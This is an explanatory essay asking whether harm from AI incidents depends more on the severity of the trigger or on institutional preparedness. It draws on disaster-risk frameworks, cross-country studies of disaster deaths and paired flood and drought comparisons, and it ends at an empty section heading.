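# What determines the harm from AI incidents: the severity of the trigger or the preparedness of institutions

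## What it means to say that one factor matters more

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails or somebody misuses it, the harm depends partly on the failure or misuse and partly on the surrounding conditions: the safeguards around the system, the people and computers within its reach, and the institutions that notice the problem and act on it. Developers and governments that want to reduce the harm have to decide how much effort to put into each. Disaster researchers have debated a similar choice since the 1970s, and much of the evidence comes from their field.

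In 1645, an earthquake in the Philippines reduced the Spanish colonists' baroque stone buildings to ruins, while the local palm and bamboo huts were easy to rebuild, according to *Classifications and Concepts*, a survey of how historians and social scientists describe disasters. The difference in material damage came from how people built. But the stone buildings would have stood without the earthquake, so it is reasonable to blame either the earthquake or the masonry.

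### Terms

A trigger event is the failure, misuse or natural event that starts a chain leading to harm. Harm is the final loss: deaths, injuries, money, disrupted services, violated rights. Trigger size is how large the trigger event is before any defence takes effect, measured separately from the harm it causes. In seismology, the Richter scale measures the shock, while the Modified Mercalli Intensity scale also covers damage to buildings and effects on people. A magnitude 7 earthquake under an empty desert is a large trigger event that may harm nobody.

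Several other terms come from disaster research, which commonly refers to the terminology that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in February 2017. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause loss. Each hazard has a location, an intensity or magnitude, a frequency and a probability. The UN list includes technological hazards such as infrastructure failures and factory explosions. Exposure means the people, assets and systems that a trigger event can reach, and vulnerability is how readily they suffer damage. If two hospitals run their admissions through the same AI service, both are exposed to its failure, but the one without a paper procedure to fall back on is more vulnerable.

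A safeguard is a measure, put in place before an event, that stops the event or limits its reach, such as a filter on a system's outputs or a rule that a person must approve each payment. Preparedness consists of the plans, staff, tools and authority that an organisation arranges in advance for detecting an event, containing it and recovering from it. Institutional capacity is the broader ability of a government or organisation to make rules, enforce them and act on them. An organisation can have one without the other. A ministry, for example, may have a well-drafted plan for AI failures but lack the people to carry it out, which is why the UN text adds that preparedness needs institutional, legal and budgetary support.

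The usual definition of "AI incident" comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. It covers any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists the harms that count: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the paper behind the OECD definition, classes near misses as "AI hazards" rather than incidents.

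Perset and Aranda also define an "AI disaster" as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. The same malfunction could therefore be a disaster in a small state without a response team and only a serious incident in a state that has one. Because a count of AI disasters partly reflects preparedness, it is a poor measure of how large the triggers were.

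### How the factors combine

UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017), an entry in the terminology of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, describes potential loss as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. The entry leaves the form of the function open. PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk*, a guide for practitioners, multiplies: risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Risk in this sense includes the chance that the hazard occurs at all. For a single event that has already begun, the chance drops out and the response comes in:

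harm = (trigger size × exposure × vulnerability) − harm that the response averts

Suppose an AI tool that screens housing benefit applications develops a fault and wrongly rejects 50 applications a week in each office (trigger size). 200 offices use the tool (exposure), and staff fail to catch one wrong rejection in ten (vulnerability). Without a response, 50 × 200 × 0.1 = 1,000 families a week would lose their benefit. If officials notice and restore 600 of the payments before the rent falls due, the harm falls to 400 families.

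Safeguards can act on any of the three factors. Testing before release might find the fault and remove the trigger event, or it might lower the 50. Releasing the tool to 20 offices first would cut the 1,000 to 100. Having a second person read each rejection would lower the one in ten. Preparedness mainly affects the last term, since the 600 restored payments depend on whether somebody was watching the figures, had the authority to override the tool and knew how. UNDRR calls the risk that remains after effective safeguards "residual risk", and adds that emergency response and recovery must still be ready for it.

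The product in brackets is the harm that would have followed if nobody had responded. Observers see only the 400, which makes the line between vulnerability and response hard to draw in practice. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) considered defining vulnerability as harm without a societal response but judged that definition too difficult to apply.

The multiplicative formula is a fair first approximation between thresholds but a bad one at them, where a safeguard's effect changes abruptly. An embankment holds back every flood below its height and then fails all at once, so a small rise in the water level can have no effect or let the flood through. Some software safeguards do the reverse and cap the loss from large faults. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) buys supplies under a $1,000 spending limit,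 a fault that wastes $400 will waste $800 if it doubles in size, but a fault that has already reached the limit will waste no more when it doubles.

### Three meanings of "depends more on"

In the 1970s O'Keefe, Westgate and Wisner argued in *Nature* that planners should regard the population's vulnerability as "the real cause of disaster", a line that *Classifications and Concepts* treats as seminal. This was a useful correction to people who spoke of disasters as acts of nature. But it is hard to defend if harm is a product of several factors, because harm is then zero whenever any one of them is zero. Asking which factor really causes the harm is like asking whether a rectangle's area comes from its length or its width. The claim that harm depends more on one factor than on another needs a narrower meaning, and at least three are in use.

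One factor can matter more in the sense that it is associated with a larger share of the variation in harm across a set of cases. That share depends on which cases are included as well as on the factors themselves. PreventionWeb reproduces a chart of this general kind for drought risk, which shows the median contribution of hazard, exposure and vulnerability across countries. Hazard was the main driver for moderate, severe and extreme droughts, but exposure and vulnerability contributed more in the countries where risk was rising. The physics of drought is the same in both groups of countries, but the contributions differ because the mix of conditions does.

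**Effect in a given case.** An investigator imagines or simulates changing one factor in an event, holds the rest fixed, and estimates how much the harm would have changed. In the multiplicative formula, every factor has the same proportional effect. Doubling either the trigger size or the vulnerability doubles the harm, provided the response averts the same share as before. Differences appear only where the formula no longer holds, as with the embankment and the spending limit, or where one factor could have changed much more than another.

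**Harm averted per unit of money or effort** is the meaning to use when setting a budget. In the housing example, suppose that extra testing would halve the number of wrong rejections and cost $2 million, while training for staff would halve the share that they let through and cost $200,000. If officials still restore 60 per cent of the lost payments, either measure reduces the harm from 400 families to 200. The training averts ten times as much harm per dollar because of its lower price, not because of the formula.

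Which factor matters more can depend on which meaning is used, even when the facts are the same. If no office in the country has a second reader, checking does not vary among the offices, so it cannot explain why harm does. Hiring second readers may still be the cheapest way to protect families. Conversely, earthquake magnitude explains a good deal of why some earthquakes kill more people than others, but no government can lower it by spending money.

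### The same formula with different ranges

A small calculation shows how much the share of variation depends on the cases. If exposure and response are constant, harm = trigger size × vulnerability. In this example, trigger size is 1 or 10 and vulnerability is 1 or 100, with equal chances and independently of each other. Harm is then equally likely to be 1, 10, 100 or 1,000.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log10(harm) = log10(trigger size) + log10(vulnerability), and the variances of independent quantities add. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The logarithm of trigger size is 0 or 1, with mean 0.5, so every value lies 0.5 from the mean and the variance is 0.25. The logarithm of vulnerability is 0 or 2, with mean 1, so its variance is 1. Vulnerability therefore accounts for 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, of the total variance. If the ranges were swapped,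 trigger size would account for 80 per cent.

| Trigger size | Vulnerability | Variance from trigger size | Variance from vulnerability | Share of trigger size | Share of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 10 | 1 or 100 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 or 100 | 1 or 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 80% | 20% |

In both rows, doubling either factor doubles the harm. The rows differ only in how widely the cases are spread. A study of countries that all enforce strict building codes would find that earthquake magnitude explains most of the differences in deaths, while a study that adds countries without codes could find that building codes explain most of them. Both studies would be correct about their own samples.

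The relative importance of the two factors also depends on the scale used to measure harm. On the raw scale, without logarithms, vulnerability alone accounts for about 42 per cent of the variance in the first row and trigger size alone for about 29 per cent. The other 28 per cent or so comes from their interaction, because a large trigger adds 9 units of harm where vulnerability is 1 and 900 units where it is 100. Analysts often prefer logarithms for losses that range from trivial to enormous, but the raw scale is more relevant to a government concerned with total deaths, since a few extreme cases account for most of the total.

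### The missing scale for AI triggers

Any such comparison for AI requires measuring the size of the trigger, and there is no agreed way to do so. Existing scales measure harm instead. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which gives each incident 30 severity ratings from 0 to 5, covering direct, indirect and inferred harm on ten dimensions that include physical injury and privacy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a five-level scale whose top level means more than a million deaths, a threat to humanity's existence, or financial losses of at least $100 billion.

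*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses a six-level scale of harm, with a bad multi-car crash as an example near the bottom and a third world war at the top. The upper limits of the levels come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, which gives about 21 deaths for the lowest level, 714 for the next and 39,270 for the one after, before rounding. A scale like this suits losses that can cascade through a society, but it cannot show whether a loss began with a large fault or with a small one that nothing contained.

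Older schemes have the same gap. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) sorts failures by their consequences, the degree of human intention, their preventability and the stage of development at which the fault was introduced. None of these measures the severity of the trigger, and preventability depends on the available defences as much as on the fault.

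Near misses show the problem with using harm to measure the size of a trigger. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), a proposal for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention, includes among its test cases a vulnerability in a platform for AI agents. The realised harm rated 2 to 3, but exploitation of the flaw could have raised it to 4 or 5. A ranking by realised harm would place this incident among the modest ones. Even the higher rating is a guess at the harm exploitation would have caused, so it depends on who was using the platform and how well they had protected themselves.

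The severity of a trigger could be measured directly in at least four ways: by the capability of the AI system, the number of agents involved, the permissions they hold and how long they run. Capability has been measured the most, because developers test for it before release. But Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are only proxies for hazard. The scores should be among the inputs to a risk model, since they leave out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how the harm comes about. A benchmark score also tends to reflect several capabilities at once.

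There is also no standard way to weigh the candidate measures of a trigger's severity against one another. It is unclear whether a thousand agents with read-only file access for a week are a larger trigger than one agent with an administrator's password for a minute. Seismologists can reduce a complicated physical event to a single magnitude and compare earthquakes across continents. For AI, the best that looks feasible at present is to compare triggers within a narrow class, such as the same fault in the same product at different customers.

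The other difficulty is that defences affect whether an AI trigger occurs and how large it becomes. Three of the four candidate measures of size therefore reflect the defences as well as the trigger, because permissions and caps on the number of agents are safeguards, and how long a fault runs depends on how soon somebody notices it. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) includes this overlap in its model, which divides AI risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. In the model, the likelihood of a harmful event depends on both the factors that raise the risk and preventive measures, which the model places under response.

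Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can count as making the trigger less severe, if the refusals are considered part of the model, or as improving the defence against it, if they are considered a safeguard. The reduction in harm is the same either way, so which factor gets the credit depends on the classification. Perset and Aranda's account of AI hazards leans towards the wider reading of the trigger, since it includes a system's design, training and operating context as well as the model.

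This problem also arises with disasters. Landslides around Limbe in Cameroon follow heavy rain, but also deforestation of steep slopes, excavation and unregulated building, according to *Classifications and Concepts*. Still, building codes don't change the magnitude of an earthquake, whereas almost every AI trigger depends on settings that somebody chose.

Suppose that, in the first row of the table, organisations with weak defences also suffer the larger triggers, so that a trigger of size 10 always meets vulnerability of 100, and a trigger of size 1 always meets vulnerability of 1. Harm is then either 1 or 1,000, and the variance of its logarithm is 2.25. Trigger size supplies 0.25 of that and vulnerability 1.00. The remaining 1.00, or 44 per cent, comes from the two moving together, and any rule for dividing it between them is a convention. Cases in which one factor stayed roughly constant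 while the other changed would help to separate their effects, but more data of the same sort would not. Hydrologists looked for such cases when they compared 45 pairs of floods and droughts, each pair in the same place.

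## Cross-country statistics on deaths in natural disasters

Such pairs are scarce, and most of the statistical evidence on disasters comes from another method. Economists pool hundreds or thousands of events from many countries and use regression to estimate how deaths vary with one factor while the others stay fixed. A typical equation is

ln(deaths) = a + b × magnitude + c × ln(income) + d × ln(population) + e × institutional quality + error

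where "ln" is the natural logarithm and the researcher looks for the values of a to e that fit the data best. This is the multiplicative formula for harm in logarithmic form. Magnitude represents trigger size, population represents exposure, and income and institutional quality represent vulnerability and response together. If e came out at −0.2, an event of a given magnitude would kill about 18 per cent fewer people in a country that scores one point higher on institutional quality and has the same income and population.

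The coefficients b and e are in different units, so a b larger than e does not mean that magnitude matters more than governance. A one-point increase on the Richter scale is a tenfold increase in ground motion, whereas the makers of a governance index choose how much one point represents.

### Kahn's study and the comment on it

Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, compiled data on annual deaths from disasters in 73 nations from 1980 to 2002. Fewer people died in richer nations than in poorer ones, even though richer nations did not have fewer disasters. Deaths were also lower in democracies and in nations with better institutions, as measured by regulatory quality, the rule of law, control of corruption, and citizens' voice in government. Quiroz Flores and Smith (2013), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, say the result holds whichever such measure is used.

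The weak point in Kahn's analysis is the control for magnitude. Bos, Gröschl and colleagues (2022) note in *How Do Institutions Affect the Impact of Natural Disasters?* that Kahn controlled for physical magnitude only for earthquakes, using the Richter scale. The relation between income and deaths held after that control, but this does not show that it would hold for floods or storms if their magnitude were also controlled for.

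However, omitting magnitude biases the coefficients on income and governance only if magnitude is correlated with them. If rich and well-governed countries face events of the same size as other countries, the omission adds noise but little bias. Kahn's finding that richer nations had no fewer disasters suggests this is the case, and Bos and colleagues also found neither fewer disasters nor milder shocks in rich nations.

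Both studies drew their disasters from EM-DAT, a database at the Université catholique de Louvain that contains only events with substantial human or economic losses, so an earthquake that strict building codes made harmless is left out. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (Tol, 2021) describes how this selection removes a well-protected country's successes from the data.

Yamamura's (2012) comment on Kahn's study, also titled *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, disputed another of its results. Kahn had found fewer deaths in ethnically heterogeneous countries, contrary to theory. Yamamura re-estimated the equation with two measures of heterogeneity. Fractionalization is the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different groups, and polarization is highest when a population is split into two equal groups. Deaths rose with polarization but not with fractionalization.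 The comment changes what Kahn's study implies about social division, but not its findings on income, democracy and governance.

### Earthquakes, buildings and corruption

Earthquakes suit this method better than other hazards. Seismologists measure their magnitude objectively, and, as Quiroz Flores and Smith point out, the tectonic plates run through countries with very different incomes and political systems. Researchers usually also include an earthquake's depth and the local population density, since many large earthquakes strike places like the Kuril Islands, where hardly anybody lives. Earthquakes caused more than half of the 1.35 million disaster deaths between 1996 and 2015, according to PreventionWeb's *Poverty & Death*.

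Anbarci, Escaleras and Register (2005) found that deaths in earthquakes fall as income per head rises. They also argued that income inequality makes it harder for a society to agree on building codes, zoning and strengthening old structures. In a second study, of 75 countries from 1975 to 2003, they found more earthquake deaths where public officials were more corrupt. Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper (2011) found fewer deaths in richer countries and in democracies, and Bos and colleagues cite them as finding that countries with little corruption are better prepared for earthquakes.

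Construction is the likely link between a country's institutions and its earthquake deaths. Collapsing buildings cause most of these deaths, and engineers have long known how to prevent such collapses (Kenny 2009, *Why Do People Die in Earthquakes?*). In Gujarat, India, builders used a weak precast design for more than 6,000 schools in 1999–2000, and three quarters of them collapsed or suffered serious damage in the 2001 earthquake. Investigators of the 1999 Marmara earthquake in Turkey blamed badly built concrete frames and concrete with too much sand. Reinforced concrete is safer than plain masonry if it is built properly, but it is more likely to kill the people inside if it collapses.

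Kenny also cites comparisons of newer and older buildings in the same disaster. In the 1995 Kobe earthquake, buildings constructed after Japan revised its building code in 1981 were far less likely to collapse than older ones. In a Florida county that Hurricane Charley hit in 2004, homes built after new wind standards took effect in 1996 had a 60 per cent lower rate of insurance claims than older homes. Differences between countries cannot explain these results, because each comparison is within one country. Newer buildings are also less worn, however, which may explain part of the difference.

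Quiroz Flores and Smith offer a political reason why some governments do more than others to protect people from disasters. A democratic leader needs the support of much of the population, and broad protection is the cheapest way to keep it, while an autocrat can stay in power by rewarding a few supporters. Their data fit this explanation. High death tolls brought more protests and shortened leaders' time in office in democracies, but the number of deaths made little difference in autocracies.

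The size of corruption's effect on the death toll is much less certain. *Corruption Kills* (Cevik and Jalles, 2023) used a panel of 135 countries from 1980 to 2020 and reported that the gap between the least and the most corrupt implies a sixfold increase in deaths per head. The printed coefficient does not seem to support that. It is about 0.02 per point on a corruption index that runs from 0 to 6, and the outcome is the logarithm of deaths per head, so six points would raise deaths by about 13 per cent. The equation also does not control for the physical size of the events. It is plausible that corruption raises deaths, and this is consistent with the earthquake studies, but the sixfold figure is unreliable.

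### Studies with measured intensity

Tol's study partly fills the gap in EM-DAT. He combined EM-DAT's death counts with the GAME database, which holds readings from seismographs, anemometers, thermometers and rain gauges, including readings for events that hurt nobody. He could then examine separately whether an extreme event killed anyone and, if it did, what share of the population died. His main measure of institutions was tax revenue as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), a proxy for state capacity, which he defines as the ability to raise taxes and provide public goods.

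Tol used a logit regression to estimate the chance that an event kills anybody. Its coefficients apply to the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability that an event kills somebody divided by the probability that it kills nobody. The table shows the coefficients for three hazards. The last two columns come from a version with country fixed effects, which compares each country only with itself over time.

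| Hazard | Severity | Tax revenue | Income per head | Severity, within countries | Tax revenue, within countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 1.81 | −0.129 | 0.18 | 2.08 | −0.046 |
| Storms | 0.048 | −0.114 | −0.52 | 0.048 | −0.051 |
| Floods | 0.78 | −0.161 | −0.17 | 0.93 | −0.011 |

One more point on the Richter scale multiplies the odds that an earthquake kills anyone by about six. If tax revenue is measured in percentage points of GDP, one more point lowers the odds of deaths by about 12 per cent in an earthquake and 15 per cent in a flood. A country would then need tax revenue about 14 points higher to offset one extra point of earthquake magnitude. Gaps of that size exist between low-tax and high-tax countries, so both the trigger and the state make a large difference to whether anybody dies.

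The results for the other hazards are poor. Tol's data included few volcanic eruptions, monthly rainfall is a bad measure of drought, and the coefficient on temperature had the wrong sign for heatwaves.

The pattern is different among events that killed at least one person. An extra point of magnitude more than doubles the share of the population that dies in an earthquake. For storms and floods, measured severity has no statistically significant effect on that share, perhaps because a single wind speed or a month's rainfall describes the event too crudely. Higher tax revenue is associated with more deaths for all three hazards. Tol argues that states with more revenue prevent deaths in smaller events, so the events that still kill people there are more severe on average. An embankment that holds back small floods but not large ones would have this effect.

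Tol's other measure of state capacity, the share of tax revenue that comes from income taxes, gives the opposite result from total revenue for storms and floods. A higher share is associated with a greater chance of deaths but fewer deaths where there are any. With EM-DAT alone, government revenue, government spending and corruption had no significant effect on deaths, and democracies had higher death rates. The study's case for state capacity therefore depends on the better data and on one of the two measures.

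The link between tax revenue and fewer deaths also rests on differences between countries. With country fixed effects, severity still affects the chance of deaths, but the effect of tax revenue disappears. Tol attributes this to a lack of variation, since a country's tax system changes little in a few decades while its earthquakes vary in size. The published statistics fit this explanation for earthquakes and storms. For earthquakes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the within-country coefficient runs from about −0.19 to 0.10, which includes the original estimate of −0.129, and the interval for storms also includes the original estimate. For floods, the interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.06, and the original estimate of −0.161 is well outside it. Part of the apparent protection against floods may therefore come from lasting differences between countries, such as terrain or the age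 of their flood defences, rather than from taxes.

Bos and colleagues analysed 3,420 events in 159 countries between 1996 and 2010, also using measured intensities. They estimated the best result countries achieved for an event of a given intensity, allowing for income and for the density of people and capital. They defined a country's inefficiency at managing disasters as its distance from that best result. New Zealand came closest on average, followed by countries such as Canada, Japan and the United States. China, India and Brazil ranked between 20th and 40th, and most countries of sub-Saharan Africa were near the bottom.

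An increase of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in government effectiveness was associated with 20 to 29 per cent higher efficiency, and the same increase in control of corruption with 24 to 33 per cent. Both indicators come from surveys of how people perceive their institutions. Efficiency showed no clear relationship with a score for how democratic a country's constitution is.

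The effect on lives is much smaller than one would expect from those percentages. Bos and colleagues estimate that 10 per cent higher efficiency reduces deaths by 0.25 per cent, or about one life in an event of average intensity, and raises material damage by 0.7 per cent. An increase of one standard deviation in government effectiveness would then save two or three lives per event, under 1 per cent of the deaths. The model controls for income and capital, so this estimate excludes any protection that better institutions provide by making a country richer.

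Better governance does not always go with fewer deaths. Ferreira, Hamilton and Vincent (2011), in *Nature, Socioeconomics and Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, found a U-shaped relation for floods in developing countries. Where governance was weak, improvements went with fewer floods and deaths, but where it was already stronger, further improvements went with more of both. More complete record-keeping could explain at least some of the increase, since better governance seems unlikely to cause more flood deaths.

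### The fall in vulnerability since the 1980s

Comparisons over time avoid some of the problems of comparing countries. *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards* (Formetta and Feyen, 2019) estimated that human vulnerability, measured as deaths divided by the number of people exposed, fell by a factor of about 6.5 between 1980–1989 and 2007–2016. Because the measure adjusts for exposure, growth in the exposed population cannot by itself produce the trend. Tol lists the study among those that found lower vulnerability in wealthier countries.

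A fall of that size within four decades is hard to attribute to milder weather, and it suggests that what happens after a hazard strikes can change a great deal. But incomes, housing, forecasting and medical care all improved over the same period. Only some of these improvements count as preparedness, and the ratio does not separate their effects. The ratio also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the exposed area, and on a few years with very high death tolls. The drought and famine in Ethiopia in 1983 and 1984, the deadliest event in Bos and colleagues' data, fall in the first of the two decades.

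### Other explanations for the pattern

Income is the most serious alternative to institutions as an explanation for differences in disaster deaths. UN News' *Millions of natural disaster deaths could be averted by better preparedness* reports that poor countries held 11 per cent of the people exposed to natural hazards but had more than 53 per cent of the recorded deaths. That is about nine times as many deaths per exposed person as in the rest of the world. Poverty or bad government could explain this difference, because poor countries tend to have both.

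A regression can separate the effects of wealth and governance only to the extent that some poor countries are well governed and some rich ones badly. In Tol's survey of the literature, poverty is the most common correlate of vulnerability, followed by institutions, though several studies find no clear effect of institutions after controlling for other factors. His own results for storms and floods show separate effects of income and tax revenue, which is some evidence that state capacity matters apart from wealth.

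Controlling for income can understate the effect of institutions. If good institutions make countries richer and the money pays for stronger houses, the estimate attributes part of the institutions' effect to income. Leaving income out would instead credit institutions with everything that wealth buys. The true effect probably lies between the two estimates, and cross-country data alone cannot narrow the range much. Causation may also run the other way. Escaleras and Register (2016) found that disasters increase corruption, and Benali and colleagues (2019) argued that disasters drive public spending.

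Counting the dead is difficult even for a capable government. The Center for Global Development's *Haitian Death Toll Reveals Vulnerability of Poor Countries to Natural Disasters* (2011) reports that Haiti's prime minister raised the official toll of the 2010 earthquake from about 230,000 to 316,000 a year after it struck. An error of 37 per cent is tolerable when death tolls differ by factors of ten or a hundred, provided that such errors are random, but they may not be. If weak states overlook many deaths, the regressions understate the benefit of good institutions, and if weak states exaggerate tolls to attract aid, the regressions overstate it. Tol suspects that faulty reporting explains his finding that heatwaves kill a larger share of people in richer countries. None of these studies can establish whether the errors are random, because they take their death counts from EM-DAT or similar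 records and have no independent count to check them against.

A few very large disasters can also largely determine the averages. In the data of Bos and colleagues, the mean number of deaths exceeds the 90th percentile, so more than nine events in ten are below average. Resources' *Recent trends in major natural disasters and industrial accidents* reports that East Asia and the Pacific had the most disaster deaths of any region between 1945 and 1986, but that Southern Asia had the most when three very large disasters, including the 1976 earthquake in China, are excluded. According to the *Report on human cost of natural disasters*, an average disaster killed 332 people in low-income countries and 105 in high-income ones. Those averages are not adjusted for magnitude, and one catastrophe can change them substantially.

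Economists limit the influence of extreme values by taking logarithms or, like Cevik and Jalles, by replacing values beyond the 5th and 95th percentiles with the values at those percentiles. Both steps make the coefficients more stable, but the results then describe ordinary disasters best. This literature leaves mostly open whether good institutions reduce deaths by the same proportion in a once-in-a-century event, and Tol's embankment-like pattern is a reason to doubt that they do.

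If places learn from frequent and severe shocks to prepare better, the comparison could understate the effect of the trigger's severity, because the worst events would strike the best-prepared places. The evidence that places do learn is mixed. Anbarci, Escaleras and Register found that, at a given income, earthquakes are no less deadly where they are more frequent. Kenny reports that only 12 per cent of California homeowners in earthquake zones had taken protective measures in 1974, and that the share was no higher in 1989. But Miao (2019) found fewer flood deaths in countries with more experience of floods. Fixed effects partly address the possible bias by removing stable differences in preparedness between countries. In Tol's data, they slightly raised the coefficient on severity for earthquakes and floods. Learning may therefore have hidden a small part of the trigger's effect, but a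 change in which countries remained in the sample could also explain the increase.

Tol thinks the search for further correlates is nearly exhausted. He recommends studying countries before and after they reform their governments, or comparing places on either side of a border that have nearly the same terrain and weather but different institutions.

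## Comparisons of similar events with different outcomes

Both of Tol's suggestions involve comparing two cases that are alike in most respects. In a paired-event study, a researcher applies this idea to disasters by taking two events of the same kind, recording how much harm each did, and looking for what differed between them.

The choice of pair determines which factors stay fixed. Two floods in the same town share the river, terrain, climate and usually the legal system. But the town may have grown, become richer or acquired better forecasts between floods, and the later flood is rarely the same size as the first. Two neighbouring towns in the same flood share the date and the weather, but the water may have been deeper in one of them.

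Many comparisons hold neither the hazard nor the society constant. *Disasters and History*, by van Bavel, Curtis and colleagues, gives the example of a study of floods in north-west Italy and the American Midwest in 1993 and 1994. The study attributed the different human responses to political traditions and community ties. That may be correct, but the floods also differed in magnitude and scale, so it is unclear how much of the difference in response was due to the floods themselves. The book recommends comparing nearby localities that faced the same hazard. For example, after a volcanic eruption in 1812, plantations on the Caribbean island of St Vincent recovered at very different rates.

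### Forty-five pairs of floods and droughts

*The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) compares 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts. The two events in each pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. People with local knowledge wrote a report on each pair, and a core group used the reports to score the change from the earlier event to the later one, from −2 (large decrease) through 0 (no change) to +2 (large increase). Where there were numbers to compare, a change of more than about 50 per cent usually counted as large.

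The team scored hazard, exposure, vulnerability and impact. Impact is their word for harm, and it covers deaths (for floods only), direct and indirect economic losses, and intangible losses such as damage to health or cultural heritage. Vulnerability includes poor preparedness and poor official emergency management, so it covers much of the response as well as the fragility of the people and property exposed. Hazard includes the severity of the flood, which levees and reservoirs can reduce, so some of what the team scored as a milder hazard may be due to these safeguards.

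Across 26 pairs of floods, the change in impact had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the change in hazard, 0.60 with the change in vulnerability and 0.55 with the change in exposure. (A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated.) Kreibich and colleagues conclude that the three are equally important. A safer conclusion is that the sample is too small to show whether their importance differs, because a measured correlation of 0.60 from 26 pairs is compatible with a true value between about 0.3 and 0.8.

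The factors overlap, so the correlations don't give each factor's share of the variation. Their squares are 0.41, 0.36 and 0.30, which add up to more than 1. The overlap is partly because a bigger flood covers more ground and reaches more people. Hazard and exposure had a correlation of 0.55 with each other.

Vulnerability fell in 80 per cent of the pairs, usually slightly, while hazard rose in some places and fell in others. Because vulnerability varied so little, the correlation may understate how much reducing it helps. In every pair with a large decrease in vulnerability, the impact fell.

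For droughts, changes in impact correlated significantly with hazard and exposure but not with vulnerability. A sample of 19 could easily miss a moderate effect. The team also suggests that relief for one group can move the shortage to another, as when irrigation saves crops but leaves less drinking water.

The scoring may be biased because the scorers read about the preparations and the damage in the same report. Somebody who knows that a flood killed few people may judge the warnings more kindly. The team had several people review each score and repeated the analysis 1,000 times with a random 80 per cent of the pairs. The pattern for floods persisted, but neither check removes a bias that all the scorers share.

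The floods in Jakarta in 2007 and 2013 show how hard it is to separate the effect of preparedness from other causes by comparing two events. The 2007 flood killed 79 people and did €1.3 billion of direct damage, while the 2013 flood killed 38 and did €0.76 billion. Between the two floods, Indonesia set up a national disaster agency, and the city gained flood-risk maps and programmes to improve residents' emergency response. However, the 2013 flood was also smaller, a 1-in-30-year event rather than a 1-in-50-year one, and far fewer people and assets were exposed to it. The comparison therefore cannot show how many of the 41 fewer deaths were due to better preparation.

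An earlier pair of Jakarta floods, in 2002 and 2007, is more informative. The hazard score did not change and exposure rose a great deal, yet the impact fell. Of the three factors, only lower vulnerability could explain this. Cases this clear are rare. Among the 45 pairs, only vulnerability changed in three, only hazard changed in two, and only exposure changed in none.

### Events much larger than the last one

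In 18 pairs the later event was more hazardous than the earlier one. The published counts imply the following breakdown.

| Later event | Pairs | Impact rose | Impact unchanged | Impact fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat more hazardous | 11 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Much more hazardous | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Kreibich and colleagues call the seven events in the bottom row "unprecedented", in the subjective sense that local people had probably not experienced anything like them. They say these events were so hard to manage because levees, sewers and reservoirs have design limits, and because people tend to prepare after a disaster, and for one like the disaster they remember.

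In 2014, a cloudburst in Malmö, Sweden, brought rainfall expected once in 135 years, compared with once in 24 years for the city's previous flood. The water overwhelmed the combined sewers and filled basements, causing about €66 million in damage, compared with €6 million in the earlier flood. Cape Town had added a dam to its water supply in 2009 and planned how to restrict demand, but its next drought lasted four years, compared with two for the previous one, and nearly emptied its reserves.

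The seven pairs show that ordinary improvements between events rarely offset a large jump in the hazard. They do not show that preparation was useless, because the scores compare the later event with the earlier one, not with what the later event would have done to an unprepared city. If a flood is three times as large as the last one and the city has halved its vulnerability, the multiplicative formula gives 1.5 times the previous harm, even though the preparations prevented half the harm the flood would otherwise have caused.

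In two pairs of floods, the later one was somewhat more hazardous but had less impact. One pair was on the Danube in Germany and Austria, where the peak flow at one gauge rose from 7,700 cubic metres per second in 2002 to 10,100 in 2013, but the damage fell from €4 billion to €2.32 billion. Between the floods, the two countries spent around €3.6 billion on flood protection, introduced new building codes and improved their warnings, which reached many more people.

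The other success was in Barcelona, where damage fell from €33.6 million in a 1995 flood to €3.5 million in a 2018 flood. By then the city had spent about €136 million on structural measures under its sewerage plan, and it controlled the system in real time using rain gauges and water levels. But the 2018 storm seems to have been easier to handle. It brought 45 mm of rain in 21 hours, compared with 38 mm in 4 hours in 1995, so the average intensity was about 2 mm an hour instead of 9.5. This matters because sewers usually fail when rain arrives faster than they can drain it. The averages may, however, hide a short, intense burst in 2018.

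Both successes had good governance, high investment and better early warning, and the team recommends these measures more widely. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since places where losses rose had taken some of the same steps. North Carolina, for instance, established a drought council in 2003 that provided early warning, but its crop losses still rose from €497 million in the drought of 2000–2003 to €535 million in the larger drought of 2007–2009.

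### The levee effect

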